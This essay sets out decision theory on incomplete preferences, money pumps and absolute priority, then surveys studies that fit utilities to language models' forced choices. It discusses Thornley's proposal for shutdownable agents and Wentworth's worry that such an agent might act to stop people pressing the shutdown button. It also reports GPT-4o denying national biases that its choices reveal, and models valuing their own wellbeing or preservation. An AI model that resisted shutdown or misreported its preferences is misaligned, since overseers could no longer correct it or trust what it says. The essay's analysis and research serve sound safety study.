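An agent may refuse to state a trade-off rate and still have one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert's dilemma is easy to redescribe, because better equipment also saves lives. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a community may declare a value infinite while its members' choices give it a finite weight. Still, some refusals may reflect the agent's actual values. The agent may have no rate between two values, or it may give one absolute priority over the other, and these cases raise different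 problems for coherence.

### Comparable without being better, worse or equal

Suppose you can't say that a career as a lawyer would be better or worse for you than one as a philosopher. If the two were equally good, an extra $1,000 for the lawyer would make law the better career, but it doesn't seem to. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. If it works, it shows that two options can be neither better nor worse than each other without being equal.

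A sceptic can say that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and you just don't know which. Chang responds by comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea. You can judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

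She also gives a version that doesn't rely on any particular judgement. The legal salary starts so low that law is clearly worse, and rises until law is clearly better. If a single dollar can never take law from worse to better, then at some salary law is neither worse nor better. It can't be exactly equal there, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

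Many philosophers would call the two careers incomparable. Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal, a fourth relation she calls being *on a par*. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Her argument that they are still comparable uses a line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, because he is clearly more creative. If a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo.

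Chang's argument looks like the old argument that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it exploits the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way. John Broome has proposed that in hard cases it is indeterminate whether one option is better. Chang has since agreed that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and she tries to rule vagueness out with separate arguments.

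Whoever is right, a utility function can't describe such preferences. It would have to give law, philosophy, and law plus $1,000 the same number, although law plus $1,000 is better than law. An agent has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement can be used to detect this, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer whichever one is improved, while an agent with a gap in its preferences may still prefer neither.

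### Trading with a range of rates

Suppose an agent will give at most 2 units of comfort for a unit of beauty and won't sell a unit of beauty for fewer than 5. Between 2 and 5 it has no exact rate and doesn't trade. Nobody can pump it, because its holdings never fall in value if we count each unit of beauty as worth 3 units of comfort. The agent then gains at least 1 in total value whenever it buys a unit of beauty and at least 2 whenever it sells one.

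The same argument works for any number of values. If an agent has a fixed set of price lists, each with a positive price for every value, and accepts only trades that are not a loss on any list, then by the theorem about prices or a loss, its trades can never add up to a pure loss. One list is enough for this, and adding more can only make the agent refuse more trades.

The set has to stay fixed. An agent that consults only the 5-comfort list on Monday and only the 2-comfort list on Tuesday gives up 5 comfort for beauty, then trades the same beauty back for 2, losing 3 comfort overall. A gap between the most an agent will give up to get something and the least it will accept to part with it is therefore harmless when the second amount is larger. Researchers can also look for such gaps in language models.

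A set of lists can also contain more information than a range for each pair. Suppose one list assigns comfort a value of 1, beauty 2 and quiet 4, and another assigns them 1, 5 and 10. On both lists, a unit of quiet is worth 2 units of beauty, so the agent has an exact rate between those two and a range only when comfort is involved. If we recorded only the ranges against comfort, we could infer only that a unit of quiet is worth between 0.8 and 5 units of beauty.

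Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves a matching result for choices under uncertainty. When he drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility, the remaining axioms yield a set of utility functions instead of one, and any mixture of two members also belongs to the set. Likewise, adding the rates between 2 and 5 doesn't change which trades the comfort-and-beauty agent accepts, because a trade that is acceptable at both 2 and 5 is also acceptable at every rate between them.

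The agent's caution can make it miss a certain gain. Suppose someone offers it a unit of beauty for 3 units of comfort, and someone else then offers it 4 units of comfort for a unit of beauty. It refuses the first offer because it might be giving up too much comfort, and the second because it might be getting too little. Accepting both would have gained it a unit of comfort at no loss. An agent with an exact rate of r units of comfort per unit of beauty would have done better, whatever r is. If r is between 3 and 4, it accepts both offers and gains 1. If r is below 3, it accepts only the second and gains 4 − r, which is more than 1 by its own count. If r is above 4, it accepts only the first and gains r − 3, also more than 1. So refusing both offers is dominated by accepting both, even though refusing leaves the agent no worse off than it started.

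An outside observer may find it hard to tell whether someone has a range of trade-off rates or has an exact rate and hasn't yet been offered a better one. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, model people as having an upper and a lower utility for each option. They show that even when researchers know only how many people chose each option, they can sometimes reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. This requires an instrumental variable, a factor that statisticians use to separate one influence on choices from others. They apply their methods to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

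### A money pump for gaps

The cautious agent keeps what it has whenever two options are unranked. Suppose instead that an agent is willing to swap unranked options. It starts with 4 units of comfort, swaps them for a unit of beauty, and then swaps the beauty for 3 units of comfort. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a unit of comfort.

This is the money pump for *completeness*, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. An agent that prefers A+ to A, but ranks neither against B, can trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something it likes less than what it had. This pump is weaker than the diner's because the agent's preferences only permit the losing choice, whereas hers required it at some stage. The agent could have kept A+, or kept B.

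Some people in AI safety have said that theorems rule out such preferences, because any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must be open to dominated choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem says this. The one people cite most often is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which shows that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

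- *Completeness*, as defined above.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after we mix both, in the same proportion, with a chance of the same third option.
- *Continuity*: roughly, no option is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

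The theorem assumes completeness and does not mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into sure losses, but they restrict only its beliefs. The theorem about prices or a loss does not help either, because it covers only the trades that an agent accepts.

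*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would not prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and argues that this would keep it useful and willing to be shut down. The proposal deliberately builds a gap into the agent's preferences, so it would face a serious problem if capable agents had to close such gaps.

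### Remembering what one turned down

In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which takes the opposite view, Thornley gives a rule that stops the pump. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option should never settle on anything it likes less. If it gives up 4 units of comfort for a unit of beauty, it must then refuse to trade the beauty for 3 units of comfort. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it doesn't rank the beauty against the 3 units.

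The rule never makes an agent with foresight choose something it likes less than another available option. Suppose the agent can keep A or go on to a choice between B and C. It would keep A if it liked both B and C less, so if it goes on, at least one of them is not worse than A. Now suppose the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The agent must then take C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But C would then also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would have kept A.

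Thornley's broader version, the *Caprice Rule*, tells an agent to reject a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, and to choose freely among the rest. This also recovers missed gains. If the cautious agent knows that it can buy beauty for 3 units of comfort and sell it for 4, it no longer refuses both offers, though it may still accept only one.

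In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into theorems. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by its own free choice. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, tells the agent to pick any plan that is acceptable to it now and was not previously worse than another such plan. An agent that follows the rule is opportunistic when it knows what choices lie ahead. The same holds under uncertainty, including for an agent that works backwards from the last choice, as the diner did. The proofs don't require transitive preferences, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

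Petersen then considers the worry that, after enough choices under this rule, the agent might behave as if its preferences were complete. For example, an agent that has given up A+ for B has to keep B when offered A, although it never ranked B above A. He proves that if no unforeseen options appear, the agent stays free to choose among the options it found acceptable at the outset. If unforeseen options do appear, some of its choices become forced, but he proves a limit on how many. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks or is indifferent between any two in the same class but can't compare any two from different classes. Then at least as many options stay open to free choice as there are classes.

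This last result doesn't cover the comfort-and-beauty agent, because its options don't fall into separate classes. It prefers 6 units of comfort to both 1 unit of beauty and 3 units of comfort, but it doesn't rank those two against each other. Petersen does prove that the agent can still choose freely among unranked options if nothing on offer is better than any of them. It therefore keeps some of its gap, but the limit on how much it can lose doesn't apply.

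### The case for closing the gaps

Wentworth once thought there was nothing wrong with an agent that never trades mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such an agent would do better to settle on a preference between the two. Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John rates anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

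Suppose that on half their evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. They can follow four policies:

| Policy | What they eat on the two kinds of evening | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom, anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | Anchovy, pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy, anchovy | 3 | 1 |
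| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom, pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If each uses his veto, they refuse both offers, though both would do better by accepting both. So John has a reason to give up his veto on anchovy if David gives up his on pepperoni. But if the second kind of evening is twice as common as the first, a full exchange no longer helps David, whose average is 2⅓ with or without it. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to let a coin toss decide whether David gives up his veto for good. The pair can then expect as much anchovy as before, with pepperoni replacing some of the mushroom. David's expected average rises to 2⅔, and John's rises from 1⅓ to 1⅔.

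They conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to complete ones. A single agent with several sets of trade-off rates is in the same position as the pair. If it can often get a unit of beauty for 3 units of comfort and often trade one away for 4, it gains by choosing one rate in advance.

Thornley replies that this agent suffers only because it uses its vetoes one offer at a time. An agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule and avoid the waste while keeping its preference gaps. An agent that doesn't look ahead will never notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A far-sighted designer or training process could still fill in the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but Thornley points out that such a designer might want to leave them. Wentworth objects that a real agent seldom knows which offers are coming. Thornley answers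 that it can treat "take anchovy now, with a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later" as a gamble and apply the same rule.

Of the four policies in the table, the Caprice Rule excludes only "refuse both". Each of the other three matches a complete ranking. For example, "accept both" matches pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom. "Refuse both" matches none, because it would make anchovy no better than mushroom and pepperoni no better than anchovy, so pepperoni would be no better than mushroom, yet both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom. More generally, if the agent may randomise, any policy that no other policy beats on every utility function maximises some weighted sum of those functions. The proof uses the same separating-line argument as the theorem about prices or a loss.

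So Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent which wastes nothing over a foreseeable run of choices will act as though it had an exact rate. But the agent's values don't determine which rate, and before it picks a policy it has no preference between the three. It also has no reason to pick one if all the offers go in one direction. If people offer the agent beauty for 3 units of comfort but nobody ever offers to buy beauty from it, it passes up no sure gain by refusing.

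*Why Not Subagents?* describes its argument as informal. The argument assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and it has problems if they think some offer will never come. Even so, Wentworth points out that the agent in Thornley's counterexamples doesn't mind completing its preferences, and Thornley accepts this as a problem. A preference gap meant to keep an AI system safe gives little protection if the system is indifferent to losing it.

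Wentworth raises a further worry about the shutdown proposal, which is that an agent using Petersen's rule will pick a plan at the start and stick to it. If nobody presses the shutdown button in that plan, the agent might then act to stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen replies that the proposal requires the agent to have no preference between lengths of run when it compares plans, and that Thornley adds other conditions to govern what the agent then does. When Petersen wrote this, he had not yet worked out formally how his rule would combine with those conditions.

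### Absolute priority

An agent that gives one value *absolute priority* over another has no gaps in its preferences. Suppose a hospital ranks its plans by expected deaths, and uses patients' comfort only to decide between plans with equal expected deaths. It can rank any two plans, just as a dictionary can order any two words by going to the second letter when the first is the same. Its preferences contain no cycle, and nobody can money-pump it, because each trade it accepts moves it up this ranking, so it can never return to where it began.

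But no utility function that gives each outcome a single number yields this ranking, because the ranking breaks the continuity axiom. Take three outcomes: everyone lives and a patient has a good night, everyone lives and she has a bad night, and someone dies. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and third outcomes, perhaps with a tiny chance of death, to be better than the second. The hospital rejects every such gamble, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Its ranking still satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. The hospital's utility is a pair of numbers, and it compares the second numbers only when the first are equal.

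Suppose a new ward layout would give 100,000 patients a good night instead of a bad one, but would add one in a billion to the chance that somebody dies. The hospital rejects it. A hospital that treated a death as being as bad as 10 million bad nights would accept the layout, because it would count the added risk as equal to a hundredth of one bad night. Almost everything a hospital does, from choosing floor polish to scheduling breakfast, must change someone's chance of dying by at least a tiny amount. Two options therefore hardly ever have exactly equal expected deaths, so comfort hardly ever decides the first hospital's choices, even though it is officially one of that hospital's two values.

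Chang remarks that claims of absolute priority usually fail when we compare a weak example of the supposedly higher value with an excellent example of the lower one. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life is a very weak example of the higher value. Someone who says that life has infinite value but drives to the cinema takes a risk that her stated ranking forbids. This is one reason to doubt that people who refuse to put a price on a life really give it absolute priority.

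An obvious repair is to set a threshold. The hospital could refuse any plan that adds more than one in a million to the chance of a death, and weigh smaller risks against comfort at an ordinary rate. Comfort would then matter again, but the result would depend on whether the hospital judges changes separately or together. A thousand changes that each add a risk of one in two million would each fall below the threshold, although together they add about 1 in 2,000. The hospital can avoid this by applying the threshold to a whole year's plans, but its answer to a small request then depends on how much risk it has already taken that year.

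The threshold also violates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent weighs small risks of death at $10 million a life and refuses any risk above one in a million. It is offered $100 to take a risk of 1.5 in a million, and it refuses. It is then offered a coin toss, with the same deal on heads and nothing on tails. The risk is now 0.75 in a million, which it counts as a cost of $7.50, and the expected payment is $50, so it will pay $1 to enter. If the coin lands heads, it faces the original deal again and will pay another $1 to get out, so it loses $1 on tails and $2 on heads. An agent that foresees this will not enter, but it then turns down a gamble it values at $42.50 because it knows it would back out on heads.

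Absolute limits can avoid much of this if they apply to the agent's actions and not to outcomes. A hospital might refuse ever to sell organs and weigh everything else at ordinary rates. The rule removes some options before the weighing starts, so comfort still counts in choosing among the rest. It also doesn't require the hospital to spend its whole budget on reducing the chance that someone else sells an organ. But the hospital will sometimes be unsure whether a payment to a donor's family amounts to a sale. If it refuses to pay whenever there is any chance of that, tiny probabilities will again decide everything. To avoid this, it has to choose how high the chance must be before it refuses.

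## Measuring the trade-off rates of language models

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and developers train some of these models further to work as assistants. A model's trade-off rates can't be looked up in its code, but researchers can easily offer it thousands of choices, including taboo ones that people refuse to consider, and work out which rates would explain its answers.

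### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with only A or B. They tested 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary.

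A model's answers vary, so in most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times. They also asked it with the options swapped, because some models favour a particular answer letter. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so they started with a random selection, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had come up in few questions so far.

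This gives a percentage for each pair. For example, a model might choose a horse over a kayak in 70% of its answers. To turn the percentages into utilities, the researchers used a formula called a *Thurstonian model*. It assumes that the worth of each outcome fluctuates from answer to answer around a mean, μ, and that the variance, σ², measures how widely it fluctuates. The language model picks whichever outcome is worth more at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

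P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both variances are ½ and the means are 1 apart, the model picks the better outcome about 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it picks each outcome half the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the answers, and the means serve as the utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues then used the utilities to predict choices that they had left out of the calculation, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average utility of its prizes.

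### From utilities to exchange rates

To find out how much of one good a model would exchange for another, the researchers varied the quantities. An outcome was now N units of some good, such as N lives in a particular country, and they fitted a curve to its utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of one unit, and a measures how fast utility rises with the number of units. The exchange rate is the number of units of one good that has the same utility as a given number of units of another.

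GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, treated about 10 lives in the United States as equal to 1 in Japan. It valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also treated about 10 Christian lives as equal to 1 atheist life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to the paper, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

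The objection to GPT-4o's trade-off rate is moral. The rate doesn't make the model incoherent, because an agent that always gives up ten American lives for one Japanese life has no cycle in its preferences. Robert likewise has none if he always values a child's life above an old person's.

The figure of 10 to 1 also depends on both how strongly the model favours the Japanese life when the numbers are equal and how much it responds to numbers at all. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e^(g/a), where g is the gap in b. If g is 1.15 and the variances are ½, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time. The rate would be 1.8 to 1 if a is 2, 3.2 to 1 if a is 1, and 10 to 1 if a is ½. So a model that hardly distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten will have an extreme exchange rate even if its bias between countries is moderate.

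If the coefficient a on ln N differs between two goods, the trade-off rate also changes with the quantity. Suppose the utility of N units of X is 2 ln N, and the utility of N units of Y is ln N + 4.6. One unit of Y then has the same utility as 10 units of X, but 100 units of Y have the same utility as 100 units of X. The agent is coherent because both rates come from the same utility functions, but neither rate holds at every quantity.

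Each outcome contained only one good, so we can't infer from the rates what GPT-4o would do if it had already saved 1,000 Americans and 10 Japanese people and could save one more person. That depends on how the utilities of the two goods combine. If we add them, the logarithmic curve makes each further life in a country worth less than the last, and the model would switch between countries as the number saved in each grew.

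The wording of the question may also affect the measured rates, because it asks which observation implies a better state of the world, and news can imply more than it states. Suppose a model counts every life equally but infers from a patient's recovery in a poor country that the hospitals there have improved. It would prefer that news to the same news from a rich country, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it values the two lives differently.

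After the paper appeared, critics reworded the questions and found smaller gaps between nationalities. The authors replied that the rates are closer to 1 when models can reason before answering. If so, the 10 to 1 figure describes how GPT-4o answers one question with a single letter, and we should be cautious about treating it as the value the model places on a life.

### What a forced choice hides

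A model that must reply "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to pick A whichever outcome the letter stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging the answers over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and they found that this made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

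If a model picks A whichever outcome is labelled A, that is good evidence that its choice doesn't reflect a preference between the outcomes. But it doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because a model with incomplete preferences would also have to pick a letter. The small-improvement test can help distinguish the two. Suppose the choice is between a horse and a kayak. The researcher can add $10 to the kayak and ask again in both orders. If the model was indifferent, it should now choose the kayak both times. If it still picks A, the researcher can raise the sum until it chooses the kayak in both orders, then do the same for the horse. The two sums indicate how wide the gap in the model's preferences is, although a strong habit of picking A would also raise them.

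An agent that picks whichever option comes first when two seem close can also end up worse off. If a trader lists his own offer first each time, the agent will swap 4 units of comfort for a unit of beauty, and then the beauty for 3 units of comfort, as another agent did.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. They found that smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B, kept choosing the first room whatever its features, and that some estimates implied a preference for higher prices. They left these models out of their main results because they could not calculate meaningful rates for them. Mazeika and colleagues likewise dropped any good whose utilities did not fit the logarithmic curve closely enough. Both exclusions make sense for estimating rates, but a reader who sees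 only the remaining rates will think models are more orderly than they are.

### Cycles that averaging hides

The Thurstonian formula gives each outcome a single mean, so the fitted utilities can't contain a cycle. A cycle in the model's answers shows up only as poor predictions. To look for cycles, Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the model was to have cyclic preferences, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x. The probability was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

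This is an easy test, however, because the outcomes differ enormously and the researchers had already averaged the answers over both orders of the options. Any sensible ranking puts $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid strike.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, set a harder test. They took seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing, and wrote one-sentence stories in which somebody violates one of them. A model read two stories and chose the morally worse one. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity, with the stories in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across five models. They used the probability that the first word of the reply would be "1" or "2", which the models' developers let them see, instead of sampling answers.

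They applied three tests to each set:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted one ranking, with the model at least as likely as not to pick the higher-ranked violation in every pair.
- In 8 sets, they fitted one ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Six of these came from GPT-5.2.
- In 13 sets, they could have come from a model that switches between several rankings, each free of cycles.

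Even the weakest of these tests is fairly strict, because a single cycle among the 21 choices is enough to fail it. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would pass about once in 400 attempts. The results also conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Seven principles make 35 sets of three, and if each set of three had an independent 1% chance of containing a cycle, about 30% of the sets of seven would contain at least one.

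The most serious failure came from swapping the two stories. At each level of severity, the researchers compared a model's ranking, or its cycles, in the two orders, and found a difference in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, xAI's Grok judged violations of physical care the worst in one order and the second least bad in the other. These differences break coherence, because the order of two stories gives a model no reason to change its mind about which is worse. A change between severity levels could be legitimate, because the stories are different and a minor act of disloyalty may be worse than a minor injury.

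When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the test for several rankings. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and nearly agreed on the rest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, though, the ranking from the averaged answers did not match the ranking from any single set. Gemini passed the test for several rankings on its averaged answers but failed it on each of its 12 sets.

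Averaging can produce a ranking from cycles alone. Suppose a model compares three wrongs, x, y and z, and the first row of the table lists each pair in alphabetical order.

| | Picks x over y | Picks y over z | Picks x over z | Implied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 90% | 90% | 40% | A cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x |
| Options swapped | 40% | 40% | 90% | The reverse cycle |
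| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A clean ranking: x, y, z |

Averaging over the two orders is the right way to remove a position bias if the bias is the same for every pair. Here the bias differs between pairs, because the model favours whichever of x and y comes first but whichever of x and z comes second. A researcher should therefore look for cycles in each order separately before averaging. In addition, an assistant is usually given a choice only once, in one order, so it has no average to act on.

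All five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more orderly. They also took the severity of the stories from human ratings. People rated violations of physical care worse than violations of loyalty at every level, so the models may put care first partly because of the stories the researchers chose. The choice of stories affects the order in which a model ranks the values, but not whether it ranks them.

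### When the setting changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's utilities stayed stable when the prompt changed. They translated the prompt into seven languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, but none of these changes gave the model a different task.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make choices under five conditions. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in the fifth it had no setting. The models could reason at some length before choosing. The project collected over 1.2 million choices in total. To measure utilities, the researchers asked about every pair of 50 outcomes in both orders, ten times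 each, under all five conditions.

The broad ordering of outcomes barely changed between settings. The rank correlation between two settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But 61% of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two settings. The correlation can stay high when neighbouring outcomes change places because the outcomes range from nuclear war to the gift of a dollar. Choices about human lives, animals and the model's own preservation were the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

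In a separate study, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing how much randomness the model used did so in 5%.

They also report that exchange rates shift between settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for a quarter of pairs it was more than five times. Noise alone would produce some of this spread, since the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. Two settings typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates shifted the most, with a median ratio of 3.68 between highest and lowest.

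Trhlik and colleagues calculated these ratios by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing the utility of one outcome by the utility of another, so they are not exchange rates in the sense used by Mazeika and colleagues. They had to choose a zero because the Thurstonian formula uses only differences between means, so adding 10 to every utility would predict the same answers. The status quo is a natural zero, but any shift in its utility affects every ratio. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 3 and B has 1, so that A counts as three times as valuable as B. If a model likes "no change" half a unit more when writing a Reddit post, and its other utilities stay the same, A drops to 2.5 and B to 0.5. A now counts as five times as valuable, although the model chooses between A and B exactly as before.

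Even with a fixed zero, the ratio of two utilities isn't the number of units the model would exchange. Suppose saving N lives has a utility of 1 + ln N and another outcome has a utility of 3. That outcome has 3 times the utility of saving one life, but the model would treat it as equal to saving about 7 lives. So the median of 2.47 measures how far the fitted utilities move, not how much more the models would give up to save a life. The changes in rank don't depend on where zero is, so they are better evidence that the models' preferences shift with the setting.

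Whether such a shift breaks coherence depends on what the choice decides. A ghostwriter may pick different examples for a schoolteacher and for Reddit without changing her mind, and a model may do the same. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. If the choice only decides what the essay will argue, the variation may be legitimate. If it decides who receives help, the model is valuing the same life differently in different settings, and a school essay is no reason to value a life less. A trader could profit from the difference only if it exceeded his cost of switching between settings, but it could harm people even if no trader exploited it.

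Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) measured how language models trade price against quality. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, they asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some questions described the purchase as a pleasure and others as a practical errand. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the purchase was described as a pleasure. Neither greater size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect, and reasoning sometimes increased it.

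A good assistant should do some of this, because shoppers want different things. One version described a shopper considering an upgrade, and another described a shopper who wanted a routine replacement without overpaying. In another pair, the shopper paid with a gift card or from a bank account, and kept any money left over either way. The gift card raised the share of expensive choices by 36%. This is harder to defend, because a dollar left on a gift card is worth nearly as much as a dollar in the bank, so the shopper pays more for much the same product. Whichever description they saw, the models still chose the better product more often as its quality rose and less often as its price rose.

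Reusens and colleagues calculated how much models would pay for hotel room features such as a harbour view. They estimated the weight a model gave to each feature and to price in 240 choices between rooms, and the ratio of the two weights gives a price for the feature. The method assumes that a view is worth the same sum whatever else the room offers. The larger models generally put a higher price on features than guests had in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. They would pay more when choosing for a business traveller whose company covered the bill, and less when choosing for a student on a tight budget. These differences are legitimate because the assistant is spending someone else's money and ought to use that person's rates.

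The preferences of newer models also vary with the setting. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card reports that preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, though the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare.

### Buying, selling and waiting

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and a gap in that direction is compatible with coherence. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, which gave lower selling prices than buying prices for the same ordinary objects. The gap persisted when the researchers reworded the task, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that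 developers have trained models to be so helpful that they avoid prices that favour themselves.

If a model behaved this way in real trades, someone could money-pump it, like the assistant that bought computing time for more than it sold it for. But Tak and colleagues asked for prices without carrying out trades, and they reported averages over many objects. If the average selling price is below the average buying price, at least one object must have a selling price below its buying price. We can't tell from the averages whether this is common or confined to a few objects.

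This gap appeared with reasoning switched on, although Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent in other ways. Across several model families, reasoning models satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often than non-reasoning models. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B also chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by their average payoffs. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a model's buying and selling prices are consistent with each other, so researchers have to test the prices directly.

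An agent also has a trade-off rate between money now and money later. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Many people discount the future this way, and it can reverse an agent's preferences as time passes. Suppose an agent values a dollar due in t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) dollars. It prefers $1,100 in 14 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at about $458 and $455. A year later it prefers the $1,000, which is now due immediately, because it values the $1,100 at only $917. If it starts with the $1,000 and pays a dollar for each swap, it ends up with the $1,000 on the original date and has lost $2.

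This would happen to GPT-4o only if it reapplied the same curve from the present each time. If it kept to its initial valuation, it would never prefer to swap back. Questions asked on a single occasion can't show which it would do.

Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B required a lower premium for longer delays, while the larger Qwen3-8B more sensibly required a higher one. A preference for waiting is not in itself incoherent, since an agent could value money more the later it comes. But that would be an odd preference, and an unsuitable one for an assistant that manages a user's savings.

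### Do the rates guide what a model does?

All these utilities come from answers to questions. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models also followed them in open-ended replies, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But this is still a question about preferences, and it differs from the original test mainly in that the model answers in its own words.

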